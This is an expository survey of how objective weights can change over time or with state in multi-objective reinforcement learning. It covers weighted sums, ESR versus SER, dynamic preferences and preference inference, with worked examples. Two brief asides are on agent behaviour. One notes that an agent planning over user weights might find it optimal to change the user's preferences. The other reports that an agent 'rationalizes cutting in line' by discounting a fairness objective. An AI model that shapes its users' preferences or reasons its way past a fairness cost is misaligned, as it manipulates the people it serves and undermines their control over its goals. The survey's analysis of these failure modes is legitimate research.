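# Time-varying and state-dependent objective weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning

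## Objectives, weights and utility functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards at once, one for each thing its designers care about. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to produce energy, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. These aims conflict because storing more water for the irrigation season raises the risk of a flood.

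A multi-objective agent needs a rule for trading one objective against another. The simplest rule uses fixed weights. For example, it might assign one number of points to each unit of energy and another to each unit of irrigation water, then add the points into a single score. Other methods let the weights change with time, the state of the world, or the results so far. Designers of these methods disagree about what should change the weights, partly because they define the score differently.

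### The formal setting

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The multi-objective version differs only in its reward, which at step t is a vector, r_t, with one number per objective.

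A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. A policy is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if it also uses what happened earlier. One execution of a policy from start to end is a run, or episode, and the return of a run is the sum of its rewards:

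G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. For runs of limited length, researchers often add up the rewards without discounting them. The return G varies by chance from run to run. Its average over runs, V = E[G], is the value of the policy, and the value function gives this average for runs that start in each state.

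With a single objective, a policy's value is a number, and the policy with the higher value is better. Learning is also comparatively easy, because the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This recursion, the Bellman equation, underlies most standard algorithms and requires rewards to be additive. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) recalls a classic theorem that, in the single-objective case, some deterministic, Markovian policy is always optimal. With several objectives, the value is a vector. One policy may produce more energy while another causes fewer floods, and the vectors alone do not determine which is better.

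### The weighted sum and its blind spot

One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. It can be very large, so someone still has to choose a policy from it.

One way to choose between policies is to score each by a weighted sum, w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with positive weights that add up to 1. Weighting the total gives the same result as weighting each step's reward and then adding, so the designer can collapse the reward vector into one number at every step and run an ordinary single-objective algorithm. Sometimes the weights have an obvious source. For example, if each objective is the quantity of some mineral that a mine produces, the weights are the market prices.

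The method can also fail in the same mining example. Roijers and colleagues imagine an owner who can send the equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site that has both but less in total. The owner might prefer the mixed site because it at least partly satisfies both groups of clients, yet there may be no weights that select it. An example by White (1982), which the same survey retells, provides suitable numbers. Call the minerals iron and copper, and let the daily yields be (3,0) at the iron site, (0,3) at the copper site and (1,1) at the mixed site. If the equipment has to stay at one site, all three options are on the Pareto front. With weight w on iron and 1 − w on copper, the iron site scores 3w, the copper site 3(1 − w) and the mixed site 1. For any w, either the iron site or the copper site scores at least 1.5, so the mixed site never has the highest score.

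On a graph of two objectives, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum moves that line outward until it is about to leave the last available outcome, which is never one where the boundary curves inward. To see why, suppose outcome B lies below the segment that joins A and C. Then some average of A and C beats B on every objective. The weighted score of that average is the same average of the scores of A and C, so for any choice of weights at least one of the two must outscore B. The outcomes that can be selected form the convex hull, which in this literature means only the outer boundary, made up of the policies that are optimal for some weights.

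Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested this in practice in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. One of their two test environments was a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose front has such a dent. In this small game, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. They trained a separate learner for each of eleven weight settings, in steps of 0.1, and compared the results with an algorithm that learns many trade-offs at once. All the methods ended with similar hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the outcome space the solutions dominate. Across the two environments, though, the methods that relied on weights favoured certain regions of the front and often lost solutions they had found during training. A good hypervolume score is therefore weak evidence that a sweep over weights has covered the front.

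The dent disappears if the agent may mix policies. Suppose the mine's owner tosses a coin at the start of each run and sends the equipment to the iron site or the copper site for the whole run. The average yield is (1.5, 1.5) a day, which dominates the mixed site. Alternating between the two sites also works if γ is above 0.5; below that, discounting reduces the value of the second mineral too much. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result that, with stochastic policies, the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds a bound for long-run average-cost problems. For any strictly increasing way of scoring K objectives, the best policy is Pareto-optimal, and a mixture of at most K deterministic policies achieves it.

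Mixing only partly solves the weighted sum's problem. A coin toss between iron and copper is optimal only when the weights are equal, and then all iron, all copper and every mixture of the two score 1.5, so the score does not favour the balanced mixture. Randomising is also sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention a coin toss over a patient's treatment, and Hayes and colleagues a reservoir policy that has some chance of opening the gates and draining the lake onto the town below.

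### Nonlinear utility, and where to apply it

A utility function u also turns a vector into one score, but it need not be a weighted sum. Usually the only requirement is that the score never falls when one objective increases and none of the others decreases. With two objectives, u could be the smaller of the two values or the sum of their logarithms. With the sum of logarithms, doubling either objective raises the score by the same amount, so an extra unit raises the score most when added to the smaller objective. When each objective is the return of one stakeholder, a person or group whose interests the agent serves, the utility function is a welfare function, and economists call the sum of logarithms Nash welfare.

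Once u is nonlinear, the designer must also decide what to apply it to. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three options:

- Each step's reward, with the results then added up: E[Σ γᵗ u(r_t)]. They suggest this for a car that hits obstacles, since many light bumps do not amount to one violent crash.
- The return of each run, averaged afterwards: E[u(G)]. This is the expected scalarized return, or ESR. It suits a patient who will go through a treatment once and cares about that one outcome.
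- The average return: u(E[G]), the scalarized expected return, or SER. A company that processes large numbers of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay, not about any single job.

The same activity can call for either SER or ESR. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer is relaxed about starting times. Early days make up for late ones, so the average matters and SER fits. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed individually, and the commuter should use ESR.

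For a linear utility function, the three formulas give the same number. The weights can be applied before or after summing and averaging, so w·E[G] = E[w·G] = E[Σ γᵗ w·r_t]. A designer who uses fixed weights never has to choose between the formulas, which may be why the choice is easy to overlook.

They differ when utility is nonlinear, as the mine example shows. In this example, a run lasts two days without discounting, and utility is the smaller of the two tonnages.

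| Plan | Utility of each day, added | Utility of the run's return, averaged (ESR) | Utility of the average return (SER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed site on both days | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Iron one day, copper the next | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss, then one site for both days | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The mixed site is best if the owner judges each day separately, because a day spent anywhere else leaves the owner without one of the minerals. Alternating is best if the owner judges each run as a whole. If the owner judges the average across runs, the coin toss is as good as alternating, even though each coin-toss run yields six tonnes of one mineral and none of the other.

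### Three actions, three answers

In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) use an even smaller example to compare fixed weights with ESR and SER. The agent takes one step that earns no reward, then chooses among three actions with different returns: Left (9,1), Middle (4,4) and Right (1,9). Utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two returns, or equivalently the logarithm of their product.

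| Policy | Average return | Weighted sum, equal weights | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (9,1) | 5 | log 9 | log 9 |
| Middle | (4,4) | 4 | log 16 | log 16 |
| Right | (1,9) | 5 | log 9 | log 9 |
| Left or Right, half the time each | (5,5) | 5 | log 9 | log 25 |

The weighted sum is highest for Left when the first objective has more weight and for Right when the second does. Either way, the utility is log 9. Middle lies below the segment between (9,1) and (1,9), so it never maximizes the weighted sum. With equal weights, Left, Right and any mixture of the two tie.

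Under ESR the agent can evaluate each action separately, since the utility function applies to the outcome of each run. Left gives log(9 × 1) = log 9, Right also gives log 9, and Middle gives log(4 × 4) = log 16, so Middle is best. Randomising does not help, because a mixture only averages these values.

Under SER, the agent chooses the probabilities of all three actions together. Let p be the probability of Middle. Left and Right each produce ten units in total and Middle produces eight, so the two average returns add up to 10 − 2p. For a given total, a product is largest when its two factors are equal. The agent therefore does best by setting p to zero and choosing Left and Right with probability 1/2 each. Both averages are then 5, and the utility is log 25. Under SER, this stochastic policy is strictly better than every deterministic policy, which cannot happen with a single objective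 and additive rewards.

The gap between log 9 and log 25 in the last row illustrates a general inequality. The sum of logarithms is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) states that, for a concave function, the utility of an average is at least as high as the average of the utilities. A policy's SER score therefore never falls below its ESR score. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that some earlier methods used this to maximise ESR as a lower bound on SER. In the example, maximising ESR would select Middle, with a utility of log 16, although log 25 was available.

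Either policy can be the right choice. A user who gets only one run is certain to get a lopsided result from the SER policy, while a user who depends on the average over many runs loses a fifth of each objective under the ESR policy. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) ties the choice to whether the user cares about the outcome of each run or the average over many, which the table of states, actions and rewards does not specify.

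### Marginal weights

A nonlinear utility function still implies weights, but they depend on the current returns. The marginal weight of an objective is the slope of the utility function in that objective's direction, which measures how much a small increase in its return is worth at a given point. For the sum of logarithms, an objective with return R has marginal weight 1/R. At (9,1) the weights are 1/9 and 1, so a small increase in the second objective is worth nine times as much as an equal increase in the first. At (5,5) the two weights are equal.

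The more sharply a utility function curves, the more its weights change with the returns. The α-fair utilities, a common family, sum R_i^(1−α)/(1−α) over the objectives, where R_i is the return on objective i, and give each objective a marginal weight of 1/R_i^α. Setting α to 0 makes the weights constant and equal. As α approaches 1, the weights approach those of the logarithmic utility, 1/R_i. With α = 2 and returns of (9, 1), the second objective has 81 times the weight of the first. As α grows without limit, nearly all the weight goes to the objective with the lowest return.

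Ganesh and Aggarwal show how marginal weights enter the learning process under SER. Let J be the vector of average returns under the current policy, and f the utility function. To improve f(J) by small adjustments to the policy, one follows its gradient, and by the chain rule

∇f(J) = Σ_m (∂f/∂J_m) ∇J_m.

Each update improves a weighted sum of the objectives, where the weights are the slopes of f at the current averages. The update changes the averages, so the next update uses different weights.

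The three-action example illustrates this. Suppose the agent starts by always choosing Left, then gradually shifts towards whichever action scores best under the current marginal weights.

| Current policy | Average return | Marginal weights | Left scores | Middle scores | Right scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | (9,1) | 1/9 and 1 | 2.00 | 4.44 | 9.11 |
| Left ¾, Right ¼ | (7,3) | 1/7 and 1/3 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 3.14 |
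| Left ½, Right ½ | (5,5) | 1/5 and 1/5 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

At first, Right looks far better than Left because the second objective is so low. This advantage shrinks as Right is chosen more often and disappears at (5,5). It changes because we evaluate the slopes of the same utility function at different points.

Starting with the final weights, 1/5 and 1/5, and holding them fixed would not reliably find the policy with the highest utility. In *FairDICE*, Kim and colleagues explain that the implicit weight on each objective at the optimum equals the slope of its utility, which for logarithms is the reciprocal of its return. But a linear problem with those weights held fixed may have several optimal solutions with different welfare. Here, equal weights leave Left, Right and all their mixtures tied, although their SER utilities range from log 9 to log 25.

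Under ESR the weights depend on the return of the individual run, so they can change during the run. In *AETDICE*, Kim and colleagues change only the first step of the example, which now earns (2,0). The three possible returns become (11,1), (6,4) and (3,9), with utilities log 11, log 24 and log 27. The best action is now Right instead of Middle, although the agent chooses in the same state. The agent already has two units of the first objective, so more of it adds less utility. An optimal policy under ESR may therefore need to be history-dependent or use an augmented state, which is the ordinary state plus a record of the rewards so far.

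Marginal weights explain the direction of that shift, but they do not reduce ESR to a weighted sum with regularly updated weights. In the original example, Middle is the best action under ESR, and both marginal weights at (4,4) are 1/4. With those weights, Left scores 2.5 and Middle scores 2. The ranking differs because marginal weights approximate the effect of small changes in return, and the change from Middle to Left is large.

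So the weights can move even when nobody has changed the utility function. They can also move because somebody has, and the methods in the literature differ mainly in which of the following they allow to matter:

- An outside decision. The user's preferences change, or a price does. Hayes and colleagues mention military purchasing, where a new government may want a different balance from the one before.
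- The current state. A robot with a nearly empty battery may put recharging ahead of its errand.
- The rewards already received in the run, as under ESR.
- The average results of the policy over many runs, as under SER.
- Observations that bear on stakeholders' beliefs. If two stakeholders expect different things of the world, what the agent sees may shift weight from one to the other.

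## Weights set from outside that change over time

One view is that users should decide how the weights change, because the priorities are theirs. They may revise the weights at any time and for any reason, and the agent should accept the new weights and perform well under all of them. In the mining example, the weights were market prices, which change daily.

Hayes and colleagues call this the dynamic utility function scenario. They distinguish it from a "review and adjust" scenario, in which users who are unsure of their priorities review their chosen solution and then correct it. Both scenarios need policies that cover every weighting a user might ask for, so that the agent does not have to be retrained from scratch when the user's preferences change.

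### A small set of stored policies

Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the setting and a first method for it. The method relies on the fact that a policy's value vector V does not depend on the weights. Once the agent knows how much of each objective a policy yields, it can score that policy under any new weights with one inner product. When the weights change from w to w′, the agent does three things:

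1. It stores the current policy together with its value vector.
2. It computes V·w′ for every stored policy and picks the highest.
3. It continues learning from that policy under w′, instead of starting from scratch.

Suppose the agent has stored three policies with values (10,0), (7,7) and (0,10). If the first objective has weight 0.8 and the second 0.2, the policies score 8, 7 and 2, so the agent starts from the first policy. The middle policy is best whenever the first weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can therefore use these three policies for infinitely many weightings, until it learns a better policy.

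A small change in the weights also causes only a small loss. Let V be the value vector of the best policy for the old weights w, and V′ that of the best policy for the new weights w′. An agent that keeps its old policy after the change loses V′·w′ − V·w′. Since V′·w ≤ V·w, this loss is at most (V′ − V)·(w′ − w). If the first weight rises from 0.65 to 0.75 in the example, the bound is 1 and the actual loss is 0.5.

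Natarajan and Tadepalli tested the idea on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, a puzzle about a hungry donkey midway between two plates of food. In the version common in reinforcement learning, a thief may take the food from one plate while the donkey walks to the other. In both domains, a small number of policies covered the possible weights well. In *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning*, Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon (2025) also study routing, in networks of battery-powered devices where an emergency alert needs high reliability but routine monitoring should save energy.

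### One network for all weights

The 2005 method kept its estimates in tables, with an entry for each state. Tables don't work when the agent sees camera images, because it almost never sees the same image twice. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tables with a single neural network.

Their starting point was the Q-network, which estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An ordinary Q-network outputs one number per action. The conditioned network of Abels and colleagues takes the weights as an extra input and outputs a vector per action, Q(s,a;w), with one entry per objective. Learning works as follows:

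1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest w·Q(s,a;w), and sometimes a random one in order to explore.
2. It records the state, the action, the reward vector r and the next state s′. Because the reward is still a vector, the agent can reuse the record under any weights.
3. For each record in a training batch, it computes a target y_w = r + γQ(s′,a\*;w), where a\* is the action with the highest weighted score in s′. An older copy of the network supplies the Q-value in the target, which keeps learning stable.
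4. It does this twice, once with the current weights w_t and once with weights w_j drawn at random from those it has met before, and reduces the average error:

½ [ |y_{w_t} − Q(s,a;w_t)| + |y_{w_j} − Q(s,a;w_j)| ]

The first term helps the agent adapt quickly to the current weights, and the second keeps it from forgetting how to act under earlier weights, which may return.

The agent's stored experience can also be too uniform. An agent that has long collected one kind of ore has a memory full of trips to the same mines, so it has little to learn from if the other ore suddenly becomes valuable. Abels and colleagues therefore added a second memory, called diverse experience replay. When the ordinary memory is full, its oldest run becomes a candidate for the second one, and the agent keeps it if its return vector adds to the spread of returns already there. The agent keeps or discards whole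 runs because the reward often comes at the end, and a missing step would break the link between that reward and the actions that led to it.

Abels and colleagues built a benchmark called Minecart for their tests. The agent sees an image of a base and five mines, which hold varying amounts of two ores. It drives a cart to a mine, digs, and returns to the base to sell its load. The objectives are the amount of each ore sold and the fuel consumed, and the weights represent their prices. In the default version, the space of possible weights divides into seven regions, each with its own best policy.

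The weights either jumped to new random values every 50,000 steps or drifted continually, reaching a new random target every ten runs. The table gives the average regret per run, where regret is the gap between the best possible score under the current weights and the agent's score.

| Method | Rare jumps, ordinary memory | Rare jumps, diverse memory | Continual drift, ordinary memory | Continual drift, diverse memory |
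|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network without weights as input | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| A stored network for each useful policy | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned network | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Conditioned network, trained on current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |

The method in the second row is a neural version of the 2005 method. It stores policies, which works if the user leaves enough time between weight changes. With rare jumps and the diverse memory, it eventually caught up with the conditioned network. Over the last 250,000 steps their regrets were 0.063 and 0.068, which are not significantly different. With continual drift it failed because no network had time to become accurate before the objective weights changed again, so the agent discarded good new policies in favour of old ones whose value it overestimated.

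The diverse memory and the training on past weights also matter mainly when the weights rarely change, because when they drift continually, the agent's recent experience is varied enough without them.

### What later work added

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which also trains one network for all linear preferences. The method improves its estimates for each weighting by using the best trade-offs found under any weighting, and the paper proves that it converges.

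*Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds even when an adversary picks new weights before every run to make the agent perform badly. With d objectives, S states, A actions and H steps per run, its algorithm's total regret after K runs grows no faster than about √(min{d,S}·H²SAK). The average regret per run therefore shrinks towards zero as K grows, and quadrupling the number of objectives at most doubles the bound. *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration*, a 2026 conference paper, obtains strong guarantees in a setting where the weights may change from run to run or arrive only after the agent has collected its data. Its method keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines them only when given a particular weighting, because combining past outcomes under weights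 chosen later can make learning statistically unreliable.

Weight-conditioned policies have spread beyond games. *PCHC* (2026) uses one to control a humanoid robot. *ParetoSlider* (2026) conditions an image-generating diffusion model on weights over several reward functions, so that a user can vary the trade-off without retraining. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), the experimenters changed a humanoid's weights twice during each trial, and the robot moved smoothly between behaviours.

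It is less clear how reliably such agents follow their weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a conditioned agent with two agents that never see the weights, in three video games. In a team battle game, one of the agents that never see the weights had a higher hypervolume than the conditioned agent (1.33 against 0.37) and a higher expected utility, another standard measure. Expected utility assumes that the agent will use its best solution for each weighting, whether or not the weights actually lead it to that solution.

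The team therefore measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A value of 1 means that the return always rises with the weight. In Tetris the three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the battle game, the weight on destroying towers made almost no difference to the return for that objective (0.06). In Snake the correlation for one objective was −0.66, so raising its weight tended to lower its return.

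Two other papers from 2026 propose causes for such failures:

- *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames premature scalarization, in which the algorithm merges the objectives into one score before it computes the update. If an action is good for one objective and bad for another, the two signals partly cancel. In its diagnostics, 50–65% of the signal's magnitude disappeared in this way at every update.
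- *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns a common way of reusing data, in which the algorithm replaces the weights that a run was supposed to follow with the trade-off it actually achieved. A simulated one-legged robot that falls over within a few dozen steps achieves much the same trade-off whatever the weights. The policy then trains on a narrow range of weights, even though the designer requested a wide one.

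### When the weights change before the reward arrives

The main weakness of this approach would remain even with better training. For example, an agent might stand between two rooms, each a day's walk away. The left room holds 10 units of objective 1, and the right room 10 units of objective 2. Only objective 1 counts today, and only objective 2 will count tomorrow.

A weight-conditioned policy receives the current weights, (1,0). Under these weights, the left room is worth 10 and the right room is worth nothing, so the agent walks left. By the time it arrives, the weights have changed to (0,1), so it earns nothing, whereas walking right would have earned it 10.

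Even if the network's estimates were perfect, the agent would still walk left, because Q(s,a;w) is the value of an action if w stays fixed until the end of the run. Training typically draws one weight vector per run and holds it fixed, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues note. If the rooms were instead two days away and the weights switched every day, the agent would set out for one room, turn round the next morning, and never reach either.

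The successful demonstrations of switching do not test for this problem. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris to favor rotating pieces over dropping them quickly and completing combos. After a short lag, the agent rotated pieces much more often. An agent can rotate a piece at once, and a humanoid can change its pace within a few steps, so reacting to new weights is enough in these tasks. An agent that only reacts does badly when the reward comes long after the decision and the weights may change in between.

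Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023), in *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, address this by making the weights part of the state. The agent then plans over pairs (s,w), and a model of how preferences change becomes part of its model of the world. If each reward counts at the weights in force when it arrives, the Bellman equation for such pairs is

V(s,w) = max_a { w·r(s,a) + γE[V(s′,w′)] },

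where the expectation covers both the next state s′ and the next weights w′. Fixed weights are the limiting case in which w′ always equals w. Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa built both Q-learning and actor-critic versions of their method. An actor-critic algorithm trains one network to choose actions and another to predict returns.

If p is the probability that the weights switch before the agent reaches a room, then without discounting the left room is worth 10(1 − p) and the right room is worth 10p. The agent should walk right only if p is above one half. Below that, the simpler weight-conditioned policy also walks left, so planning for a change helps only if the change is more likely than not to come before the reward.

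This solution needs a forecast of the user's preferences, which may be harder to obtain than the preferences themselves. Some evidence suggests that training on changing weights helps anyway. In *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management* (2025), agents trained this way generalized significantly better across preferences than agents whose training assumed fixed ones.

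Another option is to train the agent for worst-case weight changes. *Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion*, a 2026 conference paper, trains the agent against an adversary that can change the weights at every step but is penalized for abrupt changes. On standard benchmarks, the resulting policies were more robust to weight changes within a run than ordinary weight-conditioned policies.

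Robust planning and forecasting can lead to different actions, however. Suppose there is a third room, also a day away, with 4 units of each objective. An agent with a forecast never chooses it, because for any p one of the other two rooms is worth at least 5. An agent that plans for an adversary may well choose it, because it yields 4 whether or not the weights switch. If the agent walks right instead, the adversary leaves the weights at (1,0) and the agent gets nothing. If it walks left, the adversary switches the weights, provided the penalty for switching is small enough, and the agent again gets nothing.

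Including the weights in the state also means that, if the agent's actions can affect the user's preferences, the plan that maximizes V may involve changing those preferences.

### Weights that nobody states

So far, someone has always told the agent the current weights. Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, consider the case in which nobody does. They give the example of a hungry person in a queue who waits patiently at first, then cuts in as time runs out. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), assumes that there are true weights which drift with circumstances and which the agent never observes. The agent keeps a probability distribution over them and acts as follows:

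1. A neural network reads the last three states and outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of a vector z, which has one entry per objective. The softmax function turns z into positive weights ω that add up to 1.
2. The agent draws eight candidate weight vectors from this distribution. Its critic, the network that predicts returns, estimates a value vector V(s,ω) for each. The agent keeps the candidate with the highest score ω·V(s,ω).
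3. The policy, which takes the chosen weights as an input, selects an action.

The distribution over weights is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The prior is a standard normal distribution over z, centred on equal weights. For the likelihood, Cao and colleagues assume that the recent history e is more probable under weights that give it a high score:

p(e | z) ∝ exp(β ω·G(e))

Here G(e) is the return vector that the agent estimates from its recent history, and β, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the evidence counts. The exact posterior is intractable, so they fit a normal distribution q to it by maximizing

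β E_q[ω·G(e)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term favours weights that give the estimated return a high score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distance from the prior. Two other loss terms keep ω roughly aligned with G and close to the weights chosen in step 2. This variational method trains the weight network, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy.

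The main tests used two small simulated worlds with five objectives each. In Queue, the agent waits or cuts in line, and it may face a burst of new arrivals, slower service or a sudden loss of energy. In Maze, it has up to 200 steps to reach a goal while deadlines get shorter, hazards appear and the penalty for moving grows. The table shows the mean return and the percentage of successful runs.

| Method | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
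|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.19 | 10.1% | 16.15 | 1.1% |
| Envelope Q-learning with weights set by event | −3.54 | 25.1% | 10.36 | 0.0% |
| DPI | 10.34 | 40.0% | 30.16 | 59.0% |
| PPO trained on the return | 15.01 | 1.0% | 85.55 | 0.1% |
| PPO trained on success | −5.64 | 46.9% | −15.28 | 61.1% |
| Hand-written weight rules with event signals | 14.41 | 49.3% | 40.33 | 62.9% |

DPI clearly beats the first two methods. The return in this table is a weighted sum with fixed evaluation weights, and a PPO agent trained directly on that sum earns a higher return than DPI in both worlds. A PPO agent trained directly on success succeeds more often than DPI. But DPI does reasonably well on both measures, whereas each PPO agent does very badly on the measure it was not trained for. Cao and colleagues did not include the obvious comparison, an agent trained on a fixed combination of the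 two measures.

The last row shows the results of hand-written rules with direct access to the events and to the remaining time and energy. These rules did better than DPI on every measure. They also did better in a third test, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs under changing limits on time and energy. The rules succeeded in almost every run, DPI in 81%, and a version of the envelope method in 53%. DPI is therefore most useful when the designer does not know how the weights should respond to events, or when the agent cannot detect the events directly.

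DPI probably does not infer a preference in the ordinary sense, because its evidence is the agent's own estimated returns and not anything a user said, chose or did. For example, if two objectives have estimated returns of 2 and −1 and β = 1, the posterior peaks at weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The first objective gets the larger weight because its estimated return is higher.

The same reasoning can excuse bad behaviour in Queue, where fairness appears only as a penalty for cutting in. An agent that expects to cut in predicts a negative return on fairness, which counts in the formula as evidence that fairness matters less. Cao and colleagues write that the agent in their example "rationalizes cutting in line". They report sensible responses in Maze, such as more avoidance of hazards after a surge, but the likelihood alone would not predict this, since a lower expected return on hazards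 shifts weight away from them. The experiments also include no user whose true weights could show whether an inference was correct.

It may be more accurate to describe such weights as a control setting that the agent learns to adjust in pursuit of some other goal. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) make long-term survival the explicit goal. They first train a weight-conditioned controller and freeze it. They then train a second network, with survival as its only reward, to choose which objective weights to give the controller in each state. In their simulated worlds, this method beat every fixed weighting they tried.

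Two further papers learn the weights in a similar way:

- *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to adjust the weights of a frozen walking policy, with a penalty for abrupt changes.
- *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a controller that generates new weights for each member of a team at every step.

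To learn what a particular user wants, the agent needs evidence from that user. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) uses demonstrations in a method called Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference (DWPI). DWPI first trains an agent that can act under any weights, then runs it many times under randomly chosen weights. From these runs, a second network learns to predict the weights from the total rewards. Given a new demonstration's total rewards, it estimates the demonstrator's weights in less than a second. To prepare the network for imperfect demonstrators, Lu and colleagues added wasted time steps to three quarters of the training examples.

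In a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten treasures, DWPI placed the weight in the correct range for all ten, even when the demonstrations were slightly inefficient. Two earlier methods did so for eight or nine. The ranges vary greatly in width. Any treasure weight between 0.51 and 1 leads to the largest treasure, so heading for it shows only that the demonstrator's weight is in that range.

DWPI was less accurate in a harder game with several kinds of items. In one scenario, the demonstrator gave red items a weight of 0.30, but DWPI estimated it as 0.07.

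An experimenter can check DWPI's estimates, unlike DPI's, against each demonstrator's known weights. However, the demonstrators were trained agents, and Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrations to future work. DWPI assumes that demonstrators follow a weighted sum of the objectives and act almost optimally, but people may not.

DWPI also assumes that the weights stay the same throughout a demonstration. Its network receives only total rewards, so it cannot distinguish a user who changed their mind halfway from one who wanted a compromise all along. In the two-room example, a demonstrator who knew the next day's weights in advance would walk right and collect 10 units of objective 2. DWPI would infer that they cared only about objective 2, although its weight was zero on the day they set out.

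## Priorities that depend on the current state

A designer can write down in advance which objective matters in which situation, instead of asking users for weights or inferring them. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) gives the example of a car that can drive itself on some roads. The car should prefer those roads if the driver is tired and take the fastest route otherwise. People can read such a rule, argue about it and check it one situation at a time, but few could say whether a tired driver needs a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 on comfort.

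The agent can apply the rule to the rewards or to values that it has learned separately for each objective, and this choice affects whether the rule produces the intended behaviour.

### Weighting rewards or weighting values

Let w(s) be the weights that the rule assigns to state s. If the designer applies them to the rewards, each step earns w(s)·r(s,a). This is a single number that depends only on the current state and action, so the problem is an ordinary one with the usual Bellman equation:

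V(s) = max_a { w(s)·r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] }

The value of the next state, V(s′), already includes the weights that will apply in later states. The agent therefore plans for changes in its priorities, and any standard algorithm will work. The same holds for a nonlinear utility of each step's reward because, as Mertens and colleagues point out, the designer can compute this utility at every step and treat it as one more objective with a weight of 1.

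The alternative is to learn a value Q_i(s,a) for each objective and choose the action with the highest w(s)·Q(s,a). Suppose that all these values describe the same future behaviour, and let s_t and r_t be the state and the reward vector t steps from now. The agent then maximizes the left-hand expression below, although the rule calls for the right-hand one:

E[Σ γᵗ w(s₀)·r_t]  instead of  E[Σ γᵗ w(s_t)·r_t]

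The two are equal if the weights never change. If they do change, the agent values future rewards using the current weights, which is also why the agent in the two-room example headed for the wrong room.

Separate learning adds another error. A learner that knows only objective i updates its estimate with

Q_i(s,a) = E[r_i + γ max_a′ Q_i(s′,a′)],

which assumes that objective i alone will decide every later action. Suppose one door leads to a fork with 10 units of objective 1 on the left and 10 units of objective 2 on the right, while another door leads to 7 units of each. With equal weights of ½, the separate values give the first door a score of 10, because each learner expects to choose the turn at the fork. The agent can take only one turn, so it gets a score of 5 and misses the 7 behind the other door. This happens even though the weights are fixed.

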